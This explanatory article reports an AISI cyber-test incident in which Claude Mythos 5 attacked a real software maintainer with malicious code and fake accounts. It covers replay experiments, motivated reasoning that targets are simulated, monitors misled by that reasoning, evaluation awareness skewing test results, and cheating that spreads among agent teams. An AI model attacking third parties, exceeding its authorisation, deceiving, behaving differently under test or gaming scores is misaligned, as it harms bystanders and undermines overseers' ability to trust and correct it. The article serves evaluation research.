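
### A test that reached real people

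In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and some safety filters off to see what the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

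In the worst run, after failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. An outside developer noticed the malicious code, and nobody approved it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

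The test was partly at fault, because some versions of the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs. Simon Willison, a software developer, called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Those conditions explain how the model could reach a stranger's project, but not why it went ahead with the attack.

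One possible reason is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. They then ran an experiment to find out how much that mattered.

### Sixteen clarifications and one prohibition

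A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary and the model continues from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including these:

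- the account of one of the people involved had existed since long before the exercise;
- the model had come across the project only through a coincidental keyword match;
- the people involved were not among the authorised targets;
- an attack would have consequences for real people;
- nothing in the test network used the software, so an attack would not help to solve the challenge.

The model then continued the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions, so nobody was at risk. The team ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, for a total of 225 per model. They counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

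The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, the model attacked in all 25 runs. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, the true rate was very probably at least 89%.

One further edit did make a difference. In an added section, the team described the people involved as real third parties and told the model not to attack them and to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

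Across this series of changes, most of the drop came when a prohibition was added to a summary already full of reasons not to attack. The 16 clarifications had already included the fact that these people were not authorised targets. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such limits would often come from the developer or the user, not from a summary, and a prohibition from either of them might work better.

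The count of attacks also depends on what the judge treats as continuing an attack. Models that gave up the attack typically left in place what they had already done to the maintainer. The team did not count this as continuing, so a stricter judge would have found fewer safe runs.

### The same warning, early and late

Anthropic ran its own replays, which suggest that it matters when the model considers the harm. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives these figures:

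| Stage of the task | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Nothing | Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Thoughts about harming real people, inserted into the model's earlier reasoning | It started the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | Nothing | It stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | Information that the developers were real and the approach was wrong | It stopped in 5% |

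If timing explains the difference, the boundary depends on what the model has already done as well as on what it knows. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had made its first moves against the maintainer, which may be why 16 clarifications had no effect. A test that started from the beginning with the same facts might have found safe behaviour.

But the comparison changes both the timing and the type of intervention. Anthropic altered the model's own reasoning before the attack and supplied information during it. A model may simply be influenced more by thoughts it treats as its own than by facts from elsewhere. Making the same change at both stages would separate the two explanations.

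### Asking a model where its limits are

Asking a model what it considers acceptable would take much less compute than running it 225 times. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested this approach. At each level, they separately asked the model whether continuing the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Further clarifications made these answers more frequent, but its conduct in the runs stayed the same even with 16. A developer who relied on the answers would have wrongly placed the boundary at about four clarifications.

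Other models showed the same gap. Of the seven in the main comparison, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question. When the team asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the team questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, and as the attack went on, it increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in each of the 25 runs. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

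Many of Mythos 5's arguments were poor. It sometimes took dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it was running in 2026. It also argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the exercise must have a solution, but in doing so it assumed that attacking the maintainer was the solution. The team identified 15 types of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

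Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may have favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

A model's answers can differ from its conduct because the two are outputs under different conditions. In the notation used earlier, a model working on a task under condition *x* produces *M*(*x*). When it is asked a question, its answer is the output under *x* plus the question. Training can shape the two outputs differently, and AISI's team suspects that alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

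A model's statement that it would attack therefore reveals a problem, but a statement that attacking would be wrong shows only that the model can recognise the harm. That recognition often played no part in the replayed tasks, where explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

Bad arguments can also mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in another incident, its offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning made the actions look justified. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on the written argument, but it can detect only the signs it was built to find.

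### One hundred scenarios, eight models

A single incident occupies a tiny part of the input space. To see how far the behaviour extended, AISI's team generated 100 simulated security challenges, each of which began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran each model between 200 and 500 times and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
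|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly treated the attack as forbidden or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly met obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5's zero may reflect a lack of skill that a more capable successor would not share. The rate rose in the two later OpenAI models.

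Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost zero for its successors. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test.

AISI has some grounds for this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. In individual runs of Opus 5.5 from the incident replays, the team found that suspecting an evaluation generally led the model not to attack.

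### How suspicion distorts a failure rate

By the end of 2026, some tests made models suspicious almost every time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

When suspicion is this common, even a low failure rate is hard to interpret, as a short calculation shows. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *f*<sub>1</sub> its failure rate in those runs, and *f*<sub>0</sub> its failure rate in the others. The test measures

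*F* = *s* *f*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*) *f*<sub>0</sub>.

In real use, where models seldom voice suspicion, the failure rate should be close to *f*<sub>0</sub>. Suppose that *s* is 0.96 and that the measured rate *F* is 3.1%. All of these cases are then possible:

| Effect of suspicion | *f*<sub>1</sub> (suspects a test) | *f*<sub>0</sub> (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Prevents every failure | 0% | 78% |
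| Accounts for every failure | 3.2% | 0% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the measured rate alone cannot rule them out. Running ten times as many scenarios would make the 3.1% more precise but would not narrow the range for *f*<sub>0</sub>. The tests mostly show where the model behaves safely when it suspects a test, which it usually does not when people are using it.

The bottom row of the table is plausible because a model can have two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks somebody is checking its alignment has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its target is simulated may behave worse than usual because it expects nobody to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do to a real project.

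Such results still matter, because a model can be wrong when it says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that its target was simulated, but the maintainer was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the model's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

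### Whether suspicion changes conduct

A model's suspicion that it is being tested would not matter if the model behaved the same way regardless. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution, which sets out how Claude should act. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls it evaluation invariance.

The 96% figure does not refute it, because a model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 looked for a stronger connection between awareness and behaviour, using interpretability tools to examine the model's internal state. In 43% of transcripts, an AI judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the company says little about whether those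 choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides more direct evidence, because that model misbehaved only after researchers subtracted the direction linked to recognising tests. Suspecting a test therefore changed its behaviour, unless the edit also disturbed something else. We cannot infer the size of the effect in Mythos 5.2 from this result.

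To measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers could write two versions of each scenario that differ only in their clues to a test, and assign them to runs at random. Comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because an odd scenario may both arouse more suspicion and offer more temptation to misbehave. Researchers would need about 750 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 6%.

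Such an experiment requires a version that arouses little suspicion, which is hard to write for a model that suspects a test 96% of the time. Researchers also cannot measure suspicion just by counting how often the model mentions it. When AISI's team asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned a test of alignment, although it had raised the idea in only 2% of its runs. Some of that difference may arise because asking the question prompts the model to think about the purpose. But the model can also suspect a test without writing that it does, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

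### When agents work in teams

Tests usually describe one agent working alone, which would be a limitation even if no model recognised them. Developers also run agents in teams, where each agent's input includes what the others have written and done.

Cheating here means getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored, without doing the work as intended. Suppose an agent rarely cheats when working alone but often does after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

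A teammate's accepted cheat is part of the condition *x*, and it can put an agent outside its safe operating region even if the region's boundary hasn't moved. Solo tests miss this case unless the tester knows in advance what messages teammates might send and includes them in the test. In a real team, the agents create these conditions for one another as they work.

Using more agents makes this worse. If an agent working alone cheats 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 256 independent agents cheats is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%. The consequences depend on who sees the cheating.

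Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent that sees a cheat copies it with probability 0.4. If two new agents see each cheat, it leads to 0.8 further cheats on average, and the chain dies out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, cheats. If three new agents see each cheat, it leads to 1.2 more on average, and cheating can spread until there are no new agents left to see it. A real team would be more complicated, since some agents would see several cheats and some would have cheated anyway. Still, for the same model with the same solo test results, whether cheating dies out or spreads can depend entirely on how many agents see one another's work.

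An ordinary test of a single agent does not measure how readily agents copy one another, so developers would have to test them in teams. Developers could also reduce any spread of copied behaviour without changing the model, by limiting which other agents' work each agent can see.
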